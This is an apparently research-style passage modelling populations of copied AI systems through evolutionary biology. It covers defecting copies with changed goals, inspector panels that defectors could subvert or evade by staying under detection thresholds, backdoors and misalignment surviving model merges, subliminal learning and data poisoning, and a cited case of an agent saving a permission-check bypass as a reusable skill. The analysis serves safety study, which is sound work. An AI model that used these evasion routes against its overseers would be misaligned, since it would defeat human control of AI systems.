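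The defense may also need to cover enough of the genome. Under the leading theory, the defense starts when a transposon lands in a "trap" region, which then produces RNAs against it. *piRNA Clusters Need a Minimum Size to Control Transposable Element Invasions* uses simulations to argue that these regions must make up a minimum share of the genome. *The composition of piRNA clusters in Drosophila melanogaster deviates from expectations* notes that one insertion in a trap may protect an individual, but population models require at least four per individual because offspring inherit them unevenly. It also notes that deleting three major trap regions in fruit flies did not reactivate the flies' transposons, which is a reason to doubt the theory.

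Some drivers have survived for very long periods with no known suppressor. The t haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*. Price and colleagues discuss a driver over a million years old on the X chromosome of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it have only daughters, and its frequency across the United States has hardly changed since the 1930s.

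Price and colleagues doubt that biologists have missed the suppressors, since several large studies looked for them. The species can evolve suppression, because a related subspecies suppresses a younger driver. The old driver may have won an arms race against its suppressors. It lies in a block of more than 2,100 genes that are inherited together, and the block may have accumulated so many countermeasures that no single mutation can now suppress the driver. But Price and colleagues ask why the countermeasures would remain after the suppressors they worked against had disappeared.

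We can't calculate a success rate from these cases. Presgraves and colleagues point out that drivers are easy to miss if they are weak or already suppressed, so the well-studied ones may not be typical.

### Do AI copies have a parliament?

An AI copy's weights, prompts and notes all depend on whether that copy has successors, just as the genes in a genome depend on one body. If each new copy inherits everything from one earlier copy, every part has k = 1, and none can spread at another's expense. Drive becomes possible only when new copies combine material from several sources.

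Leigh's argument works less well between separate copies. When a suppressor gene acts against a selfish gene, the body that uses resources on suppression also benefits, and so does the suppressor gene. A copy that catches a defector uses only its own resources, but all ordinary copies benefit, including those that do no policing. Selection therefore favors copies that leave policing to others, just as it favors lineages that skip checks on goals.

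Ordinary copies may police defectors anyway, because defectors threaten the goal that ordinary copies share. Genes have no such motive, but the copies' motive lasts only as long as they keep that goal. A system that controls copying could also require each copy to do its share of policing, so that the copies that benefit from policing also do the work.

The makers' main advantage over evolution is that they can build detectors before the first defector appears. They can also install a new detector in every copy on the same day, whereas a suppressor gene has to arise and then spread over many generations. Speed matters most against defectors that multiply quickly. If one defector appeared and the number doubled every day, a delay of 20 days would leave about a million defectors, only a millionth of the reference population. A delay of 40 days would be long enough for them to take over.

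Presgraves and colleagues report that suppressors often come from the drivers themselves. In *D. simulans*, for example, an altered copy of a driver gene produces small RNAs that silence the original. Operators could similarly train detectors on captured defectors, although the detectors might miss other kinds of defectors. Different versions of Segregation Distorter seem to require different suppressors, which may be why the North Carolina flies have so many.

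### Who polices the police?

In Leigh's "parliament of genes", any gene that doesn't benefit from a driver can become a suppressor, so a driver cannot escape suppression by disabling a few particular genes. A population of AI copies could imitate this by having ordinary copies inspect one another, but some of the inspectors would be defectors.

Suppose that defectors grow 1% faster per day before policing, and that they would lose 10% a day if every inspector were honest. If defecting inspectors merely ignore other defectors, policing is strong enough until defectors make up 90% of the population. If they also falsely accuse ordinary copies, and the system removes those copies at the same rate, the limit falls. With defectors at a share x of the population, their net advantage is about

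s = 0.01 − 0.1(1 − x) + 0.1x = −0.09 + 0.2x

This becomes positive at x = 45%. The power to remove copies therefore makes defecting inspectors much more dangerous, so it is safer to require several inspectors to agree before removing a copy.

How the operators choose inspectors also matters. If 1,000 permanent inspectors decided every case by majority vote, 501 defectors could control a population of a trillion. Choosing three inspectors at random for each case would make control much harder. With 100,000 defectors in the reference population, the chance that at least two of the three are defectors is about 3 × 10^-14. Even if every copy were inspected daily, defectors would control only about one panel a month. That panel would almost certainly be inspecting an ordinary copy, so the worst likely result is one false accusation.

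Random selection works only if defectors cannot influence it. The program that chooses the panels and the one that carries out their decisions would be obvious targets. Genomes have comparable weak points, because many suppressors rely on the same small-RNA machinery.

### Which defectors are not worth catching?

In Scott and West's model, a distorter stays in the population if it reduces its carrier's offspring by less than its suppressor would. A few such distorters are tolerable, but many could do serious harm. Suppose each distorter reduces its carrier's offspring by 0.1% and each suppressor reduces them by 0.15%. No single distorter would be worth suppressing, but if their effects multiplied, 1,000 of them would reduce the carrier's offspring by 63%. Scott and West avoid this problem by assuming that only the strongest unsuppressed distorter affects the trait.

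A general defense can solve the problem because the resources it uses protect against many targets at once. If one inspection used 1% of a copy's resources and caught all 1,000 kinds of weak defector, it would be well worth having, even though a separate inspection for each kind would not.

The makers should also measure harm by the effect on their goal rather than by lost reproduction, which is what drives selection. Suppose policing a certain kind of defector would use a millionth of the population's resources. If those defectors would waste only a ten-millionth even after taking over, ignoring them wastes less than policing them. But if they would abandon the makers' goal entirely, policing is worthwhile even when the defectors' advantage is tiny.

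Scott and West's reassuring result about weak distorters may not carry over either. Genes cannot plan, so selection tends to make distorters stronger until it also favours suppressing them. A defecting copy that understood the inspectors' threshold could stay below it and tell its successors to do the same. Operators could make this harder by keeping the threshold secret and occasionally inspecting a random sample of copies much more thoroughly.

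## What changes when copies merge weights or share memories?

Most of the models so far assume *strict descent*, in which each copy inherits everything from one earlier copy. A variant can then spread only if its carriers leave more successors than other copies do. But AI copies can also combine what several of them have learned. Operators can average the weights of several models (the usual form of *merging*), train one model on another's output, or let running copies read each other's notes and reuse each other's skills.

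A copied weight file passes on everything the model has learned. A parent model can instead teach a child with samples of its own output, but Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the child then learns only part of what the parent knows, and that the training takes billions of tokens and days of GPU time.

Strict descent still describes most public models fairly well. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, and found that merges were considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) nevertheless considers merging mainstream and counts thousands of merged models, some at the top of public rankings.

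### How a variant can spread without copying faster

In this section, h is the average number of other copies that adopt a rare variant from one carrier per round. If n copies carry the variant, they leave n(1 + s) successors and convert another nh copies. The next round therefore has n(1 + s + h) carriers, and their number grows when

**s + h > 0**

A note that harms the copies carrying it can still spread through sharing, as a harmful infection does among people. Suppose the note has s = −1%, so that without sharing, its carriers would run for a combined average of 100 days before the lineage ended. The note spreads if its carriers pass it to more than one other copy, on average, in that time.

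At h = 3%, the number of carriers grows by 2% a day. By Haldane's rule, a note that starts with a single carrier has about a 4% chance of spreading rather than dying out. If it spreads, it would reach half the reference population in about 3.8 years. Without sharing, the same note would have almost no chance of taking over.

Even below the threshold, sharing raises the average number of carriers to Nμ/|s + h|. With μ = 10^-12 and s = −1%, the reference population averages 100 carriers without sharing and 1,000 if h is 0.9%.

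Repairing carriers may not eliminate a shared variant, because a repaired copy can read the same note again. If operators repair a fraction c of carriers per round and the variant has no other disadvantage, its share x changes by hx(1 − x) − cx. It settles at

**x = 1 − c/h**

With h = 3% and c = 1%, two thirds of the population would carry the note. Operators could do better by making copies reject it, as vaccination prevents reinfection. In the example with s = −1% and h = 3%, the note would die out if more than two thirds of copies rejected it, because h would then fall below 1%.

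Shared libraries are much more dangerous than notes that pass between two copies. If 1,000 copies a day adopted a harmful skill from each carrier, overseers would have to catch more than 99.9% of carriers each day to stop it from spreading. Inspecting the skill before publishing it would be far easier.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe how a coding agent could start such a spread. The agent finds a way around a permission check, saves the method as a reusable skill and gets a high score for its task. Later tasks reuse the skill, and a model trained on records of that work may learn the shortcut too. Deleting the skill would not remove the shortcut from that model. Gong and colleagues suggest adding security checks to the process that selects which changes to keep, and recording which models and skills derive from which others.

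### What recombination does

Biologists call the mixing of inherited material from different individuals *recombination*. Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller argued in the early 1930s that it speeds up adaptation. Without it, two improvements end up in the same copy only if the second arises in a descendant of the first. If they arise in separate lineages, those lineages compete, and one improvement usually disappears. A population that exchanges material can combine the two, as Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) explain in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*. Gilestro found a similar effect in language models, where merges of specialist models outperformed each of their parents.

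Recombination can also stop Muller's ratchet, the gradual loss of a population's least damaged members. Suppose two files each have one error, in different places, and each new file takes each part from a randomly chosen parent. A quarter of the new files will have neither error, half will have one and a quarter will have both. Selection or inspection can then keep the undamaged ones. If operators average the two files instead, every new file has both errors at half strength.

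Exchange would also make defecting goals less likely to spread alongside unrelated improvements. Without exchange, an improvement that makes a copy multiply 10% faster carries that copy's goal with it, because operators copy the whole file. Such an improvement takes about 290 days to spread from one copy to half the reference population. If exchange separated the goal from the improvement in 1% of copies a day, only about 5% of the improved copies would still have the defecting goal by then. This assumes that the improvement and the goal lie in separable parts of the file, which may not be true of a neural network.

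When defection needs two changes, exchange can combine them from different copies, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that the outcome depends on r, the fraction of copies with both changes that lose the combination through exchange each round. A copy with both changes leaves an average of (1 + s)(1 − r) successors that still have both, where s is the reproductive advantage of having both. If s is 10%, its lineage shrinks when r is above 9.1%.

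In one example, the population has 100 million individuals and the complete combination gives a 5% advantage. When r was about half that advantage, the population acquired the combination about 20 times faster than it would have without exchange. When r was well above the advantage, it took up to about 200 times longer.

In a larger population, frequent exchange can make the wait extremely long. Suppose each change alone has a disadvantage of δ = 1% and the two together have an advantage of s = 10%. With frequent exchange, each change would have to reach about a sixth of the population, despite selection against it, before the pair could spread. Weissman and colleagues find that the logarithm of the waiting time is roughly Nδ²/s, which is a billion for the reference population, so the wait would be far longer than a trillion years.

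Frequent exchange no longer protects the population if the first steps towards defection are almost neutral, because it then hardly changes the waiting time. It also doesn't protect against a defector that needs only one change. Operators would still have to police first steps, and a small amount of sharing could make this policing more urgent.

### One variant among 100 merged copies

Suppose operators merge 100 copies of a model and replace all of them with the result. If one of the 100 has a changed goal and the others are unchanged, the outcome depends on the merging rule:

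| Merging rule | What happens to the change |
|---|---|
| Average each weight | All 100 new copies have it at 1% of its original strength |
| Take the whole changed part from a randomly chosen copy | There is a 1% chance that all 100 have it at full strength |
| Keep the largest change to each part | All 100 have it at full strength |
| Take the median (middle value) of each weight | It disappears |

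Averaging the copies' weights dilutes a modest change, but one extreme value can still make the average badly wrong. In the earlier example, a flipped exponent bit changed a weight from 0.02 to about 1,311. Averaging it with 99 correct values gives about 13.1, so all 100 new copies would have a weight more than 650 times too large. Using the median instead would keep the weight at 0.02.

Random choice doesn't select for or against the variant, since the expected number of carriers is still one. But it makes drift much stronger, because the variant ends up in either all 100 copies or none.

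Averaging also weakens selection. If operators merge random groups of 100 copies with independent differences, the variance between the merged models is a hundredth of the variance between the originals. By Price's equation, selection then has a much smaller effect. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this objection to Darwin's theory in the nineteenth century, when many people thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. If they were, a rare improvement would lose half its strength with every cross and soon vanish.

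The same dilution affects useful skills. In Gilestro's experiments, training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs canceled the benefit of having several parents, but keeping each parent's strongest contribution preserved it. Operators therefore have a reason to choose rules that preserve rare changes, even though those rules also preserve harmful ones.

They can also use selection to choose the merging rule. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a search over how much of each parent to use in each layer and over the order of the layers. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a method that evolves a population of merged models and keeps models with different strengths for longer, so later merges can combine them. Its language model experiment used no mutation, so the variation came from the starting models and their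 mixtures. A defecting trait could spread through such a system if it raised test scores or came with a skill that did.

### Does one misaligned model spoil a merge?

Early results were mixed. Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that common merging methods can pass on a single parent model's misalignment along with its skills. But Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging can weaken *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

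In one test, backdoors in models that judged the tone of film reviews worked 82–100% of the time. Averaging the weights of a backdoored model with those of a clean model reduced this to 35–66%. Averaging five models with different backdoors and one clean model reduced it to 4–48%, or 23% on average. Most of the remainder was ordinary error, since the triggers produced the attacker's answer 18% of the time even in a clean model. Merging can therefore help even when most of the merged models are compromised, as long as their backdoors differ.

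Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment, the broad change that narrow harmful training can cause, survives a merge. They merged a model trained on bad medical advice with a harmless one and measured how much of the broad misalignment remained:

| Harmless model's share of the merge | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 77% |
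| 30% | 37% | 19% |
| 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |

An equal merge almost eliminated the broad misalignment. But when the partner had also been misaligned, by training on risky financial advice, 83–96% of the misalignment remained in every mixture. The researchers merged only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so the results may not apply to merging whole models.

If a similar pattern held for 100 copies, averaging would work somewhat like the majority votes described earlier. It would remove a changed goal that few copies had but keep one that most shared.

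Models fine-tuned from the same parent may often change in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues found that two such models tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random, independent changes would produce the opposite pattern, so fine-tuning seems to push models in similar directions. The comparison used the models' published descriptions, such as their licenses, languages and tasks, so it does not show that their weights or goals changed in the same way. If sibling models' goals do change in the same way, averaging their weights would preserve the change.

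Merging brings many files together, so it is a natural time to compare them with one another and with a trusted original. Operators should test the parents before merging, because merging can weaken a trait and make it harder to detect. Zhou and Rodolà found that broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow harmful behavior behind it. When the harmless model made up 40% of the Qwen merge, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical behavior remained. Testing only for broad misalignment could therefore make the merged model look safer than it was.

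Zhou and Rodolà also found an ability that merging could not create. A model trained on two tasks together could extract a secret word from another model's internal activity 24% of the time. Two models, each trained on only one of the tasks, succeeded less than 10% of the time, and no merge of them exceeded 13%. A defecting ability that required joint training might likewise be hard to assemble by merging separate copies.

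Operators could limit accumulated drift by regularly merging each copy with a stored original. If learning shifts a goal by the same amount each round, and operators then average the copy equally with the original, the total shift approaches one round's worth instead of growing without limit. Each merge would also lose half of the useful learning. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, merging with an ancestor beat merging with another current model in every run, which suggests that it can work well for abilities.

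### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on another model's output can transfer traits that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes comes to prefer the same animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even when filters remove every visible reference to it.

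*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the transfer as a shift in the student's internal activity. The teacher's preference corresponds to a direction in that activity, and imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student in a similar direction. This helps explain why the effect is strongest when the teacher and student started as the same model.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter while the original weights stay fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, training raised a student's rate of naming wolves from 9% to 50% under the prompt used in training, but only to 13% with no system prompt.

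Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not necessary. They also tested teachers and students with different origins. This table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model trained on neutral data, and the typical increase in those cases:

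| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Copies in a unified population would usually share a base model, and traits transfer through training data most strongly between models that do. A defector could therefore influence later copies trained on its ordinary work, even if that work passed every content filter. Using a separately trained model to write the training data would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

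Pooling text from many copies may not dilute one copy's change the way averaging their weights does. Gilestro cites evidence that about 250 poisoned documents can install a rare behavior in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models learn from 20 times as much data. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. If 100 copies each wrote 10,000 training documents, a single defector would contribute 40 times the 250 documents in that evidence. Its ordinary output would probably be less effective than documents designed to install a behavior, but a defector could also design its output for that purpose.

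The same applies to original data that operators add to protect the shared goal. If a rule appears in a fraction p of the original documents, a random sample of m documents includes it at least once with probability 1 − e^(−mp). For a rule found in one document in a million, a sample of a million has only a 63% chance of including it. Targeting the sample at one topic helps a great deal. In Gilestro's simulations, a fixed amount of original data preserved about half of the rare items in a topic when all of it covered that topic, but only 7% when operators spread it over ten topics.

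## What changes when copies live in different star systems?

Copies can merge weights or share notes only if they can reach one another. If a population spreads to many stars, news may take years or millennia to travel from one system to the next. In biology, a *metapopulation* is a set of local populations that exchange members, sometimes die out, and refound one another. Here, a colony is all the copies in one star system, D is the number of colonies, and λ is the chance per round that a colony collapses and another refounds it.

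### Does dividing a population change a variant's chances?

Dividing a population among star systems often doesn't change an advantageous variant's chance of taking over. The geneticist Takeo Maruyama showed in 1970 that this chance stays at about 2s, where s is the variant's selective advantage, however many colonies there are, as long as migration is balanced. For colonies of equal size, this means each must send out as many migrants as it takes in, according to *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (Abbara and Bitbol, 2023).

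If migration is frequent and unbalanced, a variant that starts in a random colony has less than a 2s chance of taking over, and its chance depends heavily on where it starts. For example, if a central colony sends each outer colony four times as many copies as it gets back, a variant that starts in the center is four times as likely to take over as one that starts in an outer colony. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) covers an extreme case, in which five colonies form a line and migration is rare and almost entirely one-way. A variant that has taken over one randomly chosen colony then has a one-in-five chance of taking over the rest, however fit it is, because it has to be in the colony at the source.

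Earth would be such a source if it sent out copies and accepted none back. Defecting variants that arose in the colonies could not take over Earth, but a variant that arose on Earth and took over there could spread to every colony.

Collapse and refounding also change the odds. Michael Whitlock and Nick Barton published an approximation for their effect on the effective population size in 1997. For copies with one version of their heritable state, it is

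**Ne ≈ D/(2(m + λ)F)**

Here m is the share of a colony's copies that arrive from other colonies each round. F, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much more closely related copies are within a colony than between colonies. If a single copy refounds each collapsed colony and migration is very rare, F is close to 1 and Ne is about D/(2λ). Two lines of descent in different colonies can then meet only when one colony refounds the other.

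Suppose the reference population has 1,000 colonies of a billion copies each, and each colony collapses about once in 1,000 years. The effective population size (Ne) is then about 180 million, roughly 1/5,500 of the number of copies. *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* describes the same founding bottlenecks in nature and notes that older colonies can regain diversity through mutation and immigration.

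But Ne is a poor guide to what happens to advantageous variants here. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, finds that refounding by a single individual can greatly reduce such a variant's chance of taking over. If selection within colonies is strong and collapses are rare, the chance is about

2s × a/(1 + a)

where a is the number of other colonies that a converted colony would convert through migration before it collapsed. Suppose that s is 10^-6, colonies last ten million years, and each sends out one migrant per 1,000 years. Then a is 0.02, and the variant's chance is about 50 times lower than 2s, even though Ne is 1.8 × 10^12, more than the number of copies. With one migrant a year, a is 20 and the chance is only 5% lower. If founders come from many colonies instead of one, Barton finds that the chance never falls by more than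 half, because the variant can outcompete the other founders while the new colony grows.

### How fast can a variant spread through space?

In a well-mixed population, a successful variant grows everywhere at once. In space, it spreads outward from where it began. Ronald Fisher described this *wave of advance* in 1937. Just ahead of the wave the variant is rare, so its numbers there grow by a factor of 1 + s per round while migrants keep arriving from behind. The wave settles at a speed of

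**v = σ√(2s)**

where σ is the typical distance (the standard deviation) that a lineage moves per round along the direction of travel.

Suppose that each day one copy in a million moves to a neighboring star 5 light-years away. Then σ is 0.005 light-years, and a variant with s = 10^-6 advances at about 0.26% of the speed of light. It would need about 39 million years to cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide. That is much longer than the 151,000 years it would need to take over a well-mixed population of a trillion, but still short compared with a trillion years.

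Fisher's formula sets no upper limit on how fast a variant can spread, because it assumes that moves take no time. Real copies cannot travel faster than light, even if operators transmit them as files, so no variant can cross the Galaxy in less than 100,000 years, however large its advantage.

### Can policing keep up across light-years?

A warning also can't travel faster than light, so it would take about 100,000 years, or 3.65 × 10^7 daily rounds, to cross the Galaxy. In that time, a lineage with a selective advantage of s = 10^-6 per round multiplies by about 7 × 10^15 relative to ordinary copies. In a well-mixed population of a trillion, a lineage that began with one copy would outnumber the rest by about 7,000 to one when the warning arrived.

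In general, distant policing comes too late if

**s × delay > ln(N)**

with the delay in rounds. At that point, a lineage that survives its early rounds has grown from one copy to half the population. For a trillion copies, ln(N) is 27.6, which gives these limits:

| Net advantage s | Longest useful delay |
|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 76,000 years |
| 10^-4 | 760 years |
| 1% | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 276 days |

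If a colony has to report a problem and wait for instructions, the delay includes the signal's travel time in both directions. With s at 1%, the instructions have to come from less than 3.8 light-years away to arrive in time, and the nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. N should include only the copies that defectors could reach in that time, since they can't travel faster than light either. This changes the limits little because they depend on ln(N), which is still 20.7 for a billion copies.

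The delay between colonies matters much less if each colony polices itself. Local inspectors can make s negative by catching defectors fast enough, whether the next colony is 5 or 50,000 light-years away. Each colony can also keep a saved original and compare incoming files with it, without consulting other colonies.

Colonies would still depend on each other for some defenses against defectors. If one colony learns to detect a new kind of defector, colonies on the other side of the Galaxy have to wait 100,000 years for the method or work it out themselves. If defectors take over a colony's policing, only outsiders can restore it. Neighboring colonies can also warn others about ships the defectors send out. If a ship left at 99% of the speed of light, a warning sent a year later would overtake it within 100 light-years. The warning would never overtake a transmitted file, because both travel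 at the speed of light.

Local policing also depends on colonies continuing to agree about what counts as defecting. In the earlier example of learned drift, each untested concept had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of shifting. At that rate, about 36 of every 1,000 such concepts in a colony would shift over 100,000 years without outside correction. Two colonies could each police themselves faithfully and still come to regard each other as defectors.

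### What happens at the frontier?

When a population expands into empty space, the newest colonies descend from the few copies that happened to be at the edge. A variant there can become common without any advantage, an effect called *gene surfing*. In 2007, Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the color of a fluorescent protein and grew a drop of the mixture on a plate. The center stayed mixed, but the expanding rim separated into single-color sectors. Only cells near the edge had room to spread, so chance differences among a few cells determined the color of the growth beyond them.

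Even a variant that policing would normally remove can spread at the frontier of settlement ("surf"). With a mutation rate of μ = 10^-12 and a 1% disadvantage, one copy in 10^10 is a defector. If colonists settled 100 billion stars, and a random running copy founded each colony, defectors from loyal colonies would found about ten new colonies on average. Those ten would have no ordinary copies to police the defectors, and later colonies founded from them would start with the defecting goal.

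This is easy to prevent. If each expedition carried three randomly chosen copies and a majority decided which goal to install, the expected number of colonies that start with a defecting goal would fall to about 3 × 10^-9. Sending the saved original would be even simpler, provided someone checked it on arrival.

### Do the fastest colonizers win?

Selection also acts at the frontier, because the first to arrive can claim an empty star. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody enforces property rights over unsettled stars. Under these assumptions, if the expansion lasts long enough, the colonists at its edge will be those that keep up the highest average speed, whatever their ancestors wanted.

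In the model, on average only one of all the probes launched from a star at the leading edge survives to found a colony. If more survived, some colonists could give up some of the extra colonies to expand faster, and their descendants would pull ahead. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survives the trip, doubling a probe's resistance to damage raises its odds to one in a million, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher probe. Few colonists stay far behind the front, and those who do try to leave quickly, so large settled regions could look empty and contain vast unused resources.

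How much the fastest lineage gains depends on how far the expansion goes. Suppose colonists spread from the center of a flat disk with a radius of 50,000 light-years, and a faster lineage starts 1,000 light-years out. As the front moves outward to radius R, each edge of that lineage's sector turns through an angle of

√(ρ² − 1) × ln(R/1,000)

where ρ is its speed divided by everyone else's. If it is 0.1% faster, it ends up with about 5% of the disk. If it is 10% faster, it gets half. Small differences in speed therefore matter less in one galaxy than in Hanson's limit of a very long expansion. Colonists with other aims could also postpone them until the front had passed, as Shulman's argument about growth suggests, and lose little speed.

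Frontier selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that settlement distances are short in Hanson's model, which allows many generations of selection, whereas long-range colonization involves only a few. In the disk, hops of 5 light-years would mean 10,000 generations between the center and the rim. If the makers instead launched a probe from home to every star, there would be only one generation and almost no frontier selection.

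Coordination could prevent the race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the mix of colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met when the ones before it are not, and competition decides the future when none are met, then the chance that humanity does not choose its future is at least 12.5%.

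A defensive advantage would do less at the frontier than in settled space, because it lets a slow colony keep its star but whoever arrives first still gets the next empty one. To protect the frontier, one power has to settle everything first or stop others from leaving. Forethought thinks a dominant institution could stop departures through surveillance. It also warns that independent groups could send colonists in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible. Any effort to prevent Hanson's race should therefore come before the first ships leave.

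### What if mutated probes eat the others?

A defecting variant might also use other copies as raw material. Astronomers have studied this possibility because it might explain why we see no alien probes. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulates a network of 500 stars in which "prey" probes build copies from local material and "predator" probes build copies only by consuming prey. The simulation starts with both kinds at one star, so it doesn't model how often predators arise.

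With R thousand prey and P thousand predators at a star, and travel between stars left out, the main version of the model has these rates of change per million years:

- Prey: 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP
- Predators: RP − P

Both are zero when R = 1 and P is about 0.43. Each star could support 20,000 prey without predators. Predators reduce that by 95%, to about 1,000 per star, which still leaves half a million in the network. When Forgan varied the prey's growth rate from star to star, the totals kept rising and falling, with a main period of nearly nine million years. Forgan concludes that predators would not hide the probes from us. In Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*, he said the total "can stay very high, even with predators present".

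The prey survive in this model because predators starve without them. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, find that assumption unrealistic, since a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. When they let predators use other resources too, the predators replaced the original probes, which died out, even though the predators grew more slowly than the originals on those resources alone. This would happen after a single mutation event.

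Chen and colleagues therefore advise against programming probes to stop gathering resources when they mutate too much to recognize the originals. Linking resource gathering to recognition might produce predators that eat only the originals, which would reduce the total number of probes. This advice suits designers who want as many probes as possible, but a shutdown rule would still make sense for designers who want to preserve a goal, since they should prefer fewer probes to a galaxy full of mutants. Neither model includes policing, so both show what happens if nobody tries to remove the predators.

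Distance gives the original probes some protection. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predators that arise behind an expanding front can't catch it, because they also have to stop to replicate. Even predators that stopped less often could overtake the front in only one direction. The argument applies only while the probes have empty space to expand into, and it doesn't cover predators that arise at the front.

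### Does separation protect the shared goal?

A variant that takes over one colony need not take over the others, especially if they refuse its files. Suppose the reference population is split into 1,000 regions, each with a billion copies, and the regions never exchange anything. For a variant with s = 10^-6 and μ = 1.4 × 10^-21, a connected population would produce one successful variant on average in a trillion years and have a 63% chance of losing the shared goal everywhere. The separated population would also produce one on average, but it could take over only the region where it arose, so the other 999 would keep the goal.

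Separation endangers the original goal when defectors have only a very slight disadvantage. At s = −10^-11 and μ = 10^-12, a connected population of a trillion was practically safe, but the expected number of takeovers in a population of a billion was about 360. Each of the 1,000 regions would have a billion copies, so the original goal would probably disappear from all of them. If defectors have a disadvantage of 1%, a region of a billion copies is as safe from drift as the whole population.

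These figures assume that the regions change independently, which they might not if they all started with the same flawed file.

Copies in different star systems might change in different ways and then fight. Phil Torres, writing in Nautilus, uses ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture of hostile colonies "largely flawed and unpersuasive". For copies, the danger depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attackers do, a takeover by defectors in one region could be enough to destroy loyal colonies elsewhere, even if those colonies had kept out every defecting file.

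The expansion of the universe will eventually rule out such attacks between distant galaxies. On standard estimates, everything outside our Local Group of galaxies will be out of reach within about 150 billion years. For roughly 85% of the reference population's trillion years, then, colonies in different groups could not exchange even a message. A group that had lost its last saved original would also be unable to get a replacement from outside.
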